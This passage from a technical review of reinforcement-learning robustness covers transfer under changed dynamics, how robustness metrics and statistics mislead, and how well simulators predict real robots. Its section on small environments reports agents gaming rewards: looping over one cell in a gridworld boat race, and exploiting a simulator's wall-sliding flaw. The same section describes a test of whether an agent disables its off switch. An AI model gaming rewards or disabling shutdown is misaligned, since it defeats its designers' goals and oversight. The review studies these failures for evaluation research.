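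The maze result is less informative about transfer than it seems. When Lyu and colleagues trained SAC directly in the altered mazes, it had not reached the goal after 5 million steps, so it is unsurprising that agents with 1 million source steps and 0.1 million target steps also failed. They may not have found the goal often enough to learn anything they could transfer.

Later work gives this explanation some support. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used recorded data from both the source and the target, including successful routes. Their method, LoDADA, groups similar states together and trains a separate classifier for each group. It then keeps more source transitions from the groups where source and target are hard to tell apart. Across six altered medium-sized mazes, LoDADA had the highest total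 score of the methods compared, with both source datasets. Most of the methods that Lyu and colleagues tested still scored 0 when they had recorded target data but had to explore the source live.

The evidence on how the size of the shift affects transfer was weak at first. The two tasks in the main text were Ant with severely restricted ankles and a two-legged walker with moderately altered legs. Almost every method did well on Ant, but this doesn't show that a larger shift is easier than a smaller one, because the tasks also differ in the robot and the kind of change.

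Xia and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested all four levels of both friction and gravity on all four robots. LoDADA was the best method on 18 of these 32 tasks. Its scores can be compared for 16 pairs of a larger and a smaller shift in the same direction, such as five times normal gravity and twice normal. Larger shifts were usually harder, with lower scores in 11 pairs and higher scores in five. One exception was HalfCheetah, which scored 71 under five times normal gravity and 28 under twice normal. Some exceptions may arise because scores are measured relative to an expert that also has to run in the changed environment. If the expert struggles under five times normal gravity, a high score is easier to reach.

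Lyu and colleagues compared learning curves in the source and target environments on two tasks, Ant with half the normal friction and the walker with restricted feet. On the Ant task, VGDF, which keeps only the source transitions whose estimated value seems plausible in the target, did well in the target but poorly in the source. DARC learned fairly good source policies but typically struggled in the target. Most other methods did well in both. These results show that a good source score can mislead, but two tasks are too few to tell how often. The agents also trained with target data, so the comparison is weak evidence about policies trained only in the source.

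Agents trained on expert source data sometimes transferred worse than agents trained on mediocre data. One possible reason is that an expert's recordings cover a narrow range of movements, which may be the wrong ones for the changed robot.

### Does the source data help at all?

Lyu and colleagues were surprised that plain SAC did so well on pooled source and target data. But they compared it only with methods that also used source data, so the result does not show that the source data helped. Showing that would require a comparison with an agent trained on the target data alone.

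*RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) makes this comparison with recorded data on eight ODRL tasks. The researchers trained the offline algorithm IQL once on about a million source transitions plus 5,000 target transitions, and once on the 5,000 target transitions alone. The last column shows their own method, RIFT.

| Change | Robot | IQL, both datasets | IQL, target data only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
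| Half gravity | Ant | 10.1 | 29.8 | 40.8 |
| Half gravity | HalfCheetah | 42.0 | 2.6 | 47.3 |
| Half gravity | Hopper | 14.1 | 52.7 | 60.4 |
| Half gravity | Walker2d | 30.6 | 26.7 | 46.5 |
| Resized limbs | Ant | 65.5 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Resized limbs | HalfCheetah | 22.8 | 19.0 | 57.9 |
| Resized limbs | Hopper | 18.1 | 55.5 | 69.4 |
| Resized limbs | Walker2d | 30.8 | 49.2 | 52.8 |
| | Total | 234.0 | 312.4 | 451.3 |

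Adding the source data lowered the total score by a quarter and made the score worse on five of the eight tasks. An earlier study found the same pattern, with a total of 232.4 with the source data and 282.0 without it. The source data clearly helped only on HalfCheetah under half gravity, where the agent learned almost nothing from the target data alone.

Several specialised methods look less impressive against this baseline. DARA, the version of DARC for recorded data, scores 241.6 on the same eight tasks, which is worse than ignoring the source data. STC, which edits source transitions to resemble target ones, scores 366.5, but picking the better of the two IQL scores for each task would give 359.5, nearly as much.

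RIFT's lead is much larger. Over a wider comparison of 24 settings, it scored best in 16 and totalled 1,318.7, while STC totalled 1,045.3. RIFT learns how high-reward transitions differ from low-reward ones in the source, then applies that difference to low-reward target transitions to create artificial target data.

Won and colleagues trained RIFT with two mixtures of data for each task and reported the result from whichever earned more reward in the target environment. The published STC results also use the best settings for each environment. A designer who has only recorded target data can't compare policies in the target environment this way, so both methods would probably do somewhat worse in practice. RIFT also needs a reasonable amount of target data. It beat the better of the two IQL versions with 1,000 target transitions but not with 500.

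Generating data can also save computation when there are several targets. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a trajectory generator once on source data and reuses it, learning only a smaller guide for each new target.

### When the target changes again

A policy adapted to the target may still face another change, for example because the robot that supplied the target data keeps wearing out. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*. They reversed ODRL's arrangement, making the altered robot the source and the normal robot the target. After training, they altered the target too.

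Qiao and colleagues first tested IGDF, a method that discards source transitions that match the target poorly. A Hopper policy trained on full datasets lost 40.9 per cent of its score under medium joint restrictions and 72.4 per cent under hard ones. A policy trained with only a tenth of the target data lost even more. They suggest that a small dataset represents the dynamics inaccurately and that the policy then overfits to it.

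Their own method, DROCO, is deliberately cautious about source data. Several models learn the target's dynamics from the target data. For each source transition, every model predicts where the same action would lead in the target. DROCO then values the transition as

r + γ [V(s′) − β (V(s′) − min V(s′ᵢ))]

V is the estimated value of a state, s′ is the next state in the source, and s′ᵢ is the next state predicted by model i. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less, and β sets the level of caution. Suppose the source's next state has a value of 50 and three models predict states with values of 48, 45 and 30. DROCO uses the lowest predicted value, 30, when β = 1, and uses 40 when β = 0.5. The method resembles planning for the worst case in an uncertainty set, except that the set comes from models trained on target data instead of a range chosen by the designer.

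DROCO did best on 9 of 16 tasks when the target was unaltered. The next table shows how HalfCheetah policies performed when the target changed again. OTDF is another method that filters source transitions by their similarity to target ones.

| Method | Score before the change | Loss, mild joint restrictions | Loss, mild limb changes | Loss, strongest adversarial disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
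| DROCO | 67.4 | 19.3% | 42.1% | 37.9% |
| OTDF | 79.6 | Over 50% | 62.4% | 73.6% |
| IGDF | 47.6 | Over 50% | 78.9% | 84.0% |

Under mild joint restrictions, DROCO still scored 54.4, while OTDF fell below 40 despite starting with a higher score. Because their starting scores differed, comparing percentage losses alone could be misleading.

All the policies in this table were trained with the same source dataset, which Qiao and colleagues recorded on a HalfCheetah with restricted joints. The dataset therefore partly covered the mild joint restrictions, but it included no changes in limb size. Qiao and colleagues think this is why DROCO lost more than twice as much when the limbs changed size as it did under the mild joint restrictions. The overlap with the joint restrictions can't explain DROCO's lead over OTDF and IGDF, because they trained on the same data.

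## How robustness is scored, and how scores mislead

Researchers score robustness in several ways besides the percentage loss used in the HalfCheetah tests just described, and the choice of score can change which policy ranks highest.

### The main measures

Each measure in the table applies to a frozen policy, one that has stopped learning. The experimenter runs the policy for many episodes in the nominal environment and under each shift, then summarises the results.

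| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Average over all the conditions tested | A high return in one condition can offset a failure in another |
| Worst-case return | Lowest average return in any condition | Takes no account of how likely that condition is |
| Mean of the worst fraction (CVaR) | Average over, say, the worst tenth of results | Needs many results |
| Success rate | Share of episodes in which the agent reaches a stated goal | A near miss counts the same as a disaster |
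| Retention | Return under the shifts divided by nominal return | Favours policies that were weak to begin with |
| Catastrophe rate | Share of episodes with a stated harmful event, such as entering lava | An agent that does nothing may score perfectly |
| Normalised score | Return rescaled between two reference returns | Depends on the references |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. With 20 episodes, the mean of the worst tenth is the average of the two lowest returns, which is how *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calculates it for simulated robots. Such a small sample tends to make the policy look better than it is. If returns were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the true mean of the worst tenth would be 5, but the two lowest returns from 20 episodes would average about 7.

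The notation also varies. In that work, CVaR with α = 0.1 means the worst tenth. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020), α = 0 means the ordinary average, so the worst tenth is α = 0.9.

The score also depends on whether the worst fraction is taken over episodes or over conditions. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated episodes of each trained policy. Suppose that a success earns 100 and a failure 0, and that one policy always fails in one of ten conditions and never in the others, while another fails in a tenth of its episodes in every condition. If the experimenter pools all the episodes, the worst tenth averages 0 for both policies. If the experimenter averages each condition first, the worst tenth is a single condition, and the policies score 0 and 90.

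A score from the training period measures something different from any of these. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for learning under safety limits, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ranked methods by final reward and by how quickly they earned reward during training, and the two rankings differed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises keeping training curves separate from final test results and, for safety-critical tasks, reporting the worst case and the tail of the distribution.

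### How the measure changes the winner

Here are three invented policies, each tested in the nominal environment and under two shifts.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | 100 | 75 | 20 |
| Return under shift 1 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Return under shift 2 | 20 | 60 | 19 |
| Mean of all three | 70 | 68.3 | 19.7 |
| Mean of the two shifts | 55 | 65 | 19.5 |
| Worst case | 20 | 60 | 19 |
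| Retention | 55% | 87% | 98% |

Policy A has the highest mean only if the nominal environment is included. B has the highest mean over the two shifts alone and the best worst-case score. C has the highest retention, although it performs badly in every condition. A robot that stands still and collects the same small bonus for staying upright on every floor would retain 100 per cent of its return. Retention therefore means little without the nominal return.

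Choosing between A and B requires knowing how often shift 2 occurs and what a return of 20 involves. If shift 2 occurs with probability p and conditions are otherwise nominal, A earns 100 − 80p on average and B earns 75 − 15p, so B has the higher average only when p exceeds about 38 per cent. A is the sensible choice for a rare shift if a return of 20 means the robot works slowly, but B may be better even for a very rare shift if it means the robot often falls and breaks. A catastrophe rate would distinguish these cases, but the average return doesn't.

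Published results contain similar reversals. In tests by Zouitine and colleagues, RARL had a better worst case than plain TD3 but a lower average. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks eight algorithms that control a simulated epidemic. In one experiment, TD3 had the best total over four general measures of reliability and performance, but fell to fifth when measures specific to epidemics were added. A variant of another algorithm, DDPG, was consistently poor, like policy C, with the smallest spread of scores and a tie for the lowest median.

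Average safety costs, like average returns, can hide very bad episodes. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost stays below 25 per episode. A policy with nine episodes that cost 10 and one that costs 150 would pass, because its average is 24. Chen and colleagues instead measured the share of episodes that stayed within the cost limit, which let them distinguish two policies that opened a drawer equally often.

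### Reference returns

The usual formula for a normalised score is

S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the policy's average return. A policy that earns R_min scores 0, and one that earns R_max scores 100. Chen and colleagues use −20 and 3,234 for Hopper, and −280 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah. An extra 1,000 points of return therefore adds 31 to the score on Hopper but only 8 on HalfCheetah.

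A score of 100 can also mean different things within one benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, it is an expert's return for the walking robots, the highest possible reward for an arm that reaches towards a target, and the return the algorithm IQL earned under normal conditions for a lunar lander. Another method might well exceed IQL's return.

That arm's return is the negative of its distance from the target, so dividing raw returns would give a meaningless figure for retention. If the return fell from −1 to −2, the ratio would be 2, and the policy would seem to have retained 200 per cent of its performance. If returns are rescaled so that a return of −8.42 scores 0 and a return of 0 scores 100, the two scores are 88 and 76, and retention is a more sensible 87 per cent.

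The reference returns can come from the nominal environment or the changed one. Suppose a random policy earns 0 in both, while an expert earns 3,000 in the nominal environment and 2,000 after the change. A policy that earns 1,500 after the change scores 50 against the nominal expert and 75 against the changed-environment expert. The lower score measures how much the policy still accomplishes relative to the nominal expert, and the higher one measures how close it comes to what is achievable after the change. Chen and colleagues keep the same references under every shift, whereas Lyu and colleagues use an expert in the changed environment.

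Zouitine and colleagues score algorithms on a scale with TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1, which can exaggerate differences. The score is divided by the gap between those two algorithms' returns, so when they perform similarly on a task, small differences in return become large differences in score. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's return was only about 11 per cent higher than TD3's, so NR-MDP's return, about 25 per cent below TD3's, became a score of −2.2. This one task accounts for three quarters of NR-MDP's overall average of −0.58. Without it, the average would be −0.18.

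### Averaging over tasks and settings

Some researchers clip normalised scores to between 0 and 100, but Chen and colleagues do not. If a lander earned −600, its unclipped score would be −110, and its average with a score of 80 on another task would be −15. With clipping, the lander's score would be 0 and the average would be 40. Clipping removes the difference between a mild failure and a severe one, but without it a single disastrous task can dominate the average. Researchers can avoid this choice by reporting the score for each task.

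An average score also depends on how its parts are weighted. The main comparison by Chen and colleagues has 110 settings for online algorithms, of which 72 involve three walking robots and only eight involve the reaching arm. Chen and colleagues average the settings for each kind of change, then the kinds of change within each task, and finally the six tasks with equal weight. The three walking robots therefore make up half of the online score, but would make up 65 per cent if every setting had equal weight.

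The choice of weighting could reverse a ranking. Suppose method X scores 60 on the walking robots and 90 on the other three tasks, while method Y scores 75 and 72. X wins by 75.0 to 73.5 if tasks are weighted equally, but Y wins by 74.0 to 70.4 if settings are weighted equally. Neither weighting is correct in general, since the number of settings reflects how the benchmark was built, not how often each change occurs in use. The geometric mean of Packer and colleagues and the shift adaptation score of Wibowo and colleagues also have built-in weightings.

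Retention can also mislead when a heavier body lowers the reward for the same achievement, as in the robot tasks of Packer and colleagues. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for walking 20 metres and loses 1 point per unit of energy. If it uses 20 units with its normal body and 35 with a heavier torso, its reward falls from 80 to 65. Its retention is 81 per cent, although it walked just as far. Packer and colleagues also preferred success rates because different versions of the same robot task can have different reward formulas hidden in the code. However, a success rate depends on the chosen threshold. With their CartPole threshold of 195 steps, a policy that always lasts 194 steps scores zero.

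### Differences between training runs

Training the same algorithm twice from different random seeds produces two policies that may differ greatly in quality. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that most studies used 3 to 10 runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games and concluded that a reliable median on these games takes about 50 to 100 runs. Since few researchers can do that many, they recommend reporting intervals instead of single numbers.

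Tomilin and colleagues measured how these intervals shrink as seeds are added, training each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. Three runs can also agree by chance, which makes the interval misleadingly narrow. On two of the tasks, this made the interval narrower with three seeds than with 20.

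More seeds do not make up for too few test conditions. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent with 30 seeds each to find a ball in small mazes, then tested them repeatedly on 64 new maps. The variance of an agent's average score is

σ²_seed / n_s + σ²_seed×map / (n_s n_m) + σ²_noise / (n_s n_m n_r) + σ²_map / n_m

where n_s is the number of seeds, n_m the number of maps and n_r the number of evaluations on each map. The last term, which applies to claims about maps in general, doesn't shrink with more seeds. For the agent without memory, σ²_map was 0.0911. With 64 maps, this term alone gives an interval of ±7.4 percentage points, however many seeds the experimenter adds. An interval of ±5 points would take at least 140 maps.

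Tests of dynamics shift vary friction or pole length instead of maps. Results at three friction values support a claim about those three. Extending the claim to the values in between requires testing more of them, or a good reason to think that performance changes smoothly.

When the two agents are compared on the same fixed maps, the last term cancels. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a true gap of 20 points then takes 3 seeds, while a gap of 10 points takes 11 and a gap of 5 points takes 43. The study also gave each run a yes-or-no verdict, counting an agent as having learned the task if its success rate reached 75 per cent in two consecutive checks. Detecting a 10-point gap in the share of runs that pass would take 93 seeds. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the same saved networks with new random draws, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. These numbers come from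 one task and one algorithm, but any label such as "robust up to 1.5 times the normal mass" would have a similar problem near its cut-off.

Even a reliable gap can be misinterpreted. The agent with memory succeeded 25 points more often, but most of this advantage came from counting steps in a task with a time limit, rather than from remembering the maze. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memoryless network of the same size the current time step, it succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes on new maps, compared with 65 per cent without the time step and 95 per cent for the agent with memory. Researchers should rule out such simpler explanations before crediting a memory-based policy with inferring the dynamics.

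### Averages that leave out the failures

Training runs often split into successes and failures, with little in between. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the algorithms PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed.

Suppose that 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 490 to 630, a range that contains none of the runs. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, so more runs would narrow it even if failures stayed just as common. One standard deviation either side of the mean covers 193 to 927, which still leaves out every failure. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, here 0 to 800. But that requires a fair number of runs, because a set of five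 would have a 17 per cent chance of including no failures.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), a project in which language models design learning algorithms, shows how much the mean return can vary with the number of seeds. A run on MountainCar either reaches the goal, with a return of about −130, or fails with exactly −200. The same algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed, and −144.9 over ten.

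Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing scores with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and more stable than the median, which helps when comparing typical performance. But when measuring robustness, the outliers may be the failures of interest. If 15 of 20 runs score 80 and five score 0, the mean is 60, but the interquartile mean is 80 because it drops the five zeros. Leike and colleagues similarly dropped the worst quarter of their lava world runs. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a performance profile, which plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In this example, it would show that a quarter of the runs do not score above 0.

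### Tuning on the test

Experimenters usually try several hyperparameter settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the best. If they choose by performance under the test shift, the reported score is too high. Suppose 20 settings each have a true score of 50, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 20 measured scores will average about 59. *RLDISCOVER* also picked its final algorithms as the best of many candidates. In reruns, seven of the nine scored slightly lower than at selection.

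Reporting the highest score reached at any point in training has a similar effect. Published results had put an Atari algorithm called CURL ahead of one called DER. Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL's score came from this kind of protocol. When they scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published score.

Rerunning the chosen policy with new seeds removes the luck, but not all of the advantage. If an experimenter picked a learning rate because it worked with long poles, the policy still has an unfair advantage on those pole lengths. Packer and colleagues avoided this by choosing hyperparameters on the training version of the environment. Reveron-Fonseca tuned on separate seeds and fixed the main analysis before opening a set of 64 unseen maps for the final comparison.

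### What zero failures can prove

Suppose that a policy completes 20 independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

so a failure rate of almost 14 per cent is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. Like the 300 safe steps beside the lava that ruled out a slip chance above 1 per cent, about 300 episodes without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent. Ruling out 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

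The episodes must also be independent. If the simulator is deterministic and always starts from the same position, 20 episodes of a deterministic policy are one episode repeated. Testing five trained policies for 20 episodes each gives 100 episodes but only five training runs. Even if all five policies turn out well, up to 45 per cent of future training runs could still produce a bad policy.

These limits hold only for conditions like those in the test. A thousand safe episodes with friction between 0.5 and 1.1 provide no statistical bound on the failure rate at 0.2.

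### What to report

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that which algorithm appears best depends on the metric, the data and the amount of tuning, and that the top three can change even with 15 to 20 datasets. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends naming the training and evaluation environments, keeping them separate where possible, and comparing algorithms only on the evaluation environments.

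The claim "The policy is robust to changes in the pole" is too vague to check. Anyone making such a claim should state what changed, by how much, what the agent saw before the test and which measure they used. The table shows an invented example for cart-pole.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | The pole's length, with its mass and the push force held constant |
| By how much | From 1 metre to 11 evenly spaced lengths between 1.5 and 2 metres |
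| What the agent saw beforehand | Lengths from 0.5 to 1.5 metres in training; no reading of the length, no memory and no data from longer poles; tuning on training lengths only |
| Which measure | Share of episodes lasting at least 195 of 200 steps, at the worst of the 11 lengths |
| Result | 91 per cent on average over ten training runs, 78 per cent for the worst run and 99 per cent at the normal length, with 300 episodes per run at each length |

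## What results in small environments say about deployed systems

Even a robustness claim as precise as the cart-pole example above describes only a simulated pole, and it may not support predictions about a machine in use. Leike and colleagues argued in 2017 that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple gridworld is unlikely to behave safely in a real, safety-critical setting. They also warned that a test suite can reveal problems but can't prove that there are none.

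### What failing on a grid shows

An algorithm's failure on the grid is a reason to expect failure in the real world only if the grid is easier in every way that matters. But lava world gives the agent its input in a harder form than many real tasks do, and it limits training data more tightly.

Rainbow and A2C used a network with separate weights for every cell of the board. A network that applies the same weights across a whole image would have a better chance of recognising lava in a new place. The language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested recognised lava but miscounted columns of text, which a robot with a camera would not need to count.

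The same four language models averaged between 43.7 and 46.0, close to the maximum, on another board from the suite, where the agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. All four had negative averages in lava world, even though both boards require the agent to walk around deadly cells. Whether these models seem safe in gridworlds therefore depends on which gridworld the tester picks.

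The missing instructions also affected the results. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the goal from their prompts, partly so that models would not recognise the tasks and recite the safe answer. In the suite's boat race, an agent should sail laps around a track, but it can also collect reward by moving back and forth over one cell. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 for real progress around the track without instructions and 22.0 when instructed to complete laps. The version trained to reason at length scored 48.4 without that instruction. The missing goal therefore accounts for much of the failure but not all of it, and most deployed agents do receive a goal.

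A more serious objection is that training used only one layout, while a designer who knew that hazards might move would train on many. The failure in lava world came from a particular combination of algorithm, network, input format and training set, and a deployed system might share only the algorithm.

The best defence of the test is that it is meant to have this limit. Every designer overlooks some change, and lava world simulates an overlooked change with almost everything else removed. Leike and colleagues chose gridworlds partly because their simplicity limits confounding factors. When an agent that reliably crosses the lava starts to fail after the bridge moves by one row, the move is the cause, whereas a real robot that falls over in a new building might have failed because of the floor, the lighting, the battery or a software update.

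The agents failed because training in lava world gave them no reason to keep a safety margin. The same is true of any learner whose training never tests one, whatever its body or sensors. The claim about failure is therefore more convincing when it is about a mechanism than when it is about an algorithm. If a failure has a known cause on the grid, and nothing in the deployed system removes that cause, we should expect the deployed system to fail in the same way.

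### What passing shows

The warning about passed tests has stronger support. In another of the suite's environments, the agent's route to the goal crosses a cell that switches it off half the time. The agent can disable the switch by detouring to press a button, but a safe agent does not press it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a nearly perfect safety score. But Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had misidentified the switch-off cell as an item to collect. When it entered the cell and stopped moving, it interpreted this as having picked up the item. Its score is therefore not evidence that it would avoid disabling a clearly labelled off switch.

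Taken literally, the warning is slightly too strong. Lava world has only two test boards, so running a deterministic policy on both shows whether it dies on either, but this proves nothing about other boards. Leike and colleagues recommend combining tests with formal verification and with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

### Three conclusions and the evidence they need

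People draw at least three kinds of conclusion from a benchmark, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A certain way of failing exists | A case that others can reproduce, and a comparison that rules out other causes |
| Method A will beat method B elsewhere | The same ranking across several tasks, implementations and kinds of change, preferably including real ones |
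| A given system will fail at a given rate | Trials of that system on its own hardware, in conditions that represent its actual use |

Small environments are good for showing that a failure mode exists, because one clear case is enough. They provide some evidence about rankings but almost none about failure rates. For example, lava world's −72.5 points cannot be converted into an accident rate for any machine.

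### One robot, two rankings

Rankings can change even between two versions of the same task in the same physics simulator. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared the standard Gym (later Gymnasium) and DeepMind Control Suite versions of Hopper, the one-legged robot in many of the benchmarks above. Both use MuJoCo and reward the robot for hopping forward. The DeepMind version adds a joint, keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and lets the episode continue after a fall, whereas Gym's version ends it.

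The comparison included SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, with 30 seeds. On Gym's Hopper, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On DeepMind's Hopper, SAC struggled but learned something, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward. To test whether the rule about falls caused this reversal, Voelcker and colleagues removed it from Gym's version. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM earned about as much as before, so the rule can't explain the whole reversal.

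Whether a fall ends the episode seems to explain why DIAYN learned different behaviours in two versions of the Hopper environment. DIAYN is an algorithm that learns a variety of behaviours without any reward, by making them easy to tell apart. In its original tests on Gym's Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, it learned several ways of moving. On DeepMind's Hopper, where the episode continues after a fall, it learned to collapse into various static poses, which are easier to distinguish than movements.

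Voelcker and colleagues trained a new policy for each version and did not study robust methods, so their results do not show how dynamics shift affects rankings. The results still weaken any conclusion drawn from a single task. If the ranking of SAC and MBPO can change between two versions of Hopper, a robust method's lead of a few points on one version is weak evidence about how it would compare on a different robot. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the gains from robust methods varied between tasks. Broad conclusions may transfer better, as they did when Obando-Ceron and Castro moved from Atari to small tasks.

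### Measuring whether simulation predicts reality

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same policies in simulation and in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) with LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach given points in a room with cardboard obstacles. They scanned the room in 3D to make a simulated copy. They trained nine navigation models in other simulated buildings and tested each in both versions of the room, with three obstacle layouts, five routes per layout and three trials per route. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated tests took less than a minute.

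They summarised the agreement in a sim-to-real correlation coefficient:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here sᵢ and rᵢ are the scores of model i in simulation and in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are their averages over all models. This is the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 if the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 if the two scores have no linear relationship.

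Kadian and colleagues used two scores, the success rate and SPL. SPL gives a failed run 0 and a successful run the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The table shows the results for the simulator as a 2019 competition used it and after adjustment.

| | Competition settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
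| Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

With the competition settings, nearly every model succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched something, so these shortcuts failed badly.

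Kadian and colleagues tuned the simulator by trying every combination of sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Correlation was highest with sliding off and no random error. But they chose these settings using the same nine models that produced the final scores, which probably makes the correlation of 0.844 too optimistic. Nine models are also very few, so even ignoring the tuning, the usual approximation gives a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97.

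The real robot doesn't slide, so there is an independent reason to turn sliding off. There is no such reason to remove the random error, because the real robot's movements do vary. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may have been wrong. The result may also depend on the quality of the scan, since deleting 5 per cent of its triangles lowered the correlation by 23 per cent.

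### Robot arms, and what a high correlation leaves open

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot arms. They used simulation only to test the policies, which had learned from recordings of real robots. Across six policies, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.924 on three kinds of task, such as picking up a drink can.

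Li and colleagues also measured how badly the simulator misorders policies. For each policy, they took the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it. The average of these gaps, called the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), was 0.056 for SIMPLER, or about 6 percentage points.

The choice of policies made them easier to rank. Three of the six were the same network at different stages of training, including one from the very start, which almost any test would distinguish from a finished policy. Correlation is much less stable when the real success rates are close together, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also points out, and designers often need the most help in those cases.

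The policies also could not have learned to exploit SIMPLER's flaws, because they had not trained in it. Reinforcement learning in a simulator rewards a policy for exploiting such flaws, as the wall-sliding robots did. A high correlation for policies trained on real recordings may therefore not hold for policies trained in the simulator that tests them.

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) later tested SIMPLER with six policies, most of which Li and colleagues had not used. Each policy attempted each task 50 times in simulation and 50 times on a real arm. The correlations below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

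| Task | Correlation over six policies | Largest mismatch (successes out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0.94 | Open π0: 34 simulated, 24 real |
| Close a drawer | 0.27 | OpenVLA: 2 simulated, 46 real |
| Put a toy aubergine in a basket | 0.13 | Open π0: 45 simulated, 7 real |
| Put a toy aubergine in a sink | 0.85 | Open π0: 6 simulated, 47 real |

Simulated performance was too low for some policies and too high for others, so a fixed correction could not make it accurate. Zhou and colleagues built the simulated drawer themselves from SIMPLER's instructions, which may explain some of the errors, but it would not explain those in the basket task, which came from an existing SIMPLER scene.

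The sink task has a high correlation because Open π0 did best in both settings and the other five policies did badly in both. But the simulator underestimated Open π0's success rate, which was 12 per cent in simulation and 94 per cent in reality. The correlation can also be high when the simulator overestimates success. If every real success rate were exactly 60 points below the simulated one, the correlation would be 1.

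Combining tasks can also hide mistakes in the ranking. Suppose method A succeeds at an easy task 90 per cent of the time in simulation and 80 per cent in reality, while method B scores 80 and 90. On a hard task, A scores 20 and 10, and B scores 10 and 20. The simulator ranks the methods in the wrong order on both tasks, but the correlation over all four pairs of scores is 0.96, because both methods score much higher on the easy task in simulation and in reality. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, and sensibly also reports the MMRV for rankings within tasks.

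Some newer results are encouraging. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between success rates in its simulated picking tasks and results from 752 real trials. The correlations for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials, were positive but less certain.

### Does simulation predict robustness?

A simulator could rank policies correctly under normal conditions but wrongly predict how they respond to a change. Li and colleagues tested this for changes in appearance by varying the background, lighting, table texture and camera position, and adding distracting objects, both in simulation and in reality. Camera position and table texture affected success most in both. Patterned tables lowered success by 24 per cent in simulation and 25 per cent in reality, while plain tables in new colours lowered it by 2 and 4 per cent respectively.

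They also used simulation to predict a weakness before testing for it on a real robot. The policy Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the colouring of the simulated arm, so they wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than that of another policy that had been less sensitive in simulation. This is good evidence that simulation can identify a specific weakness.

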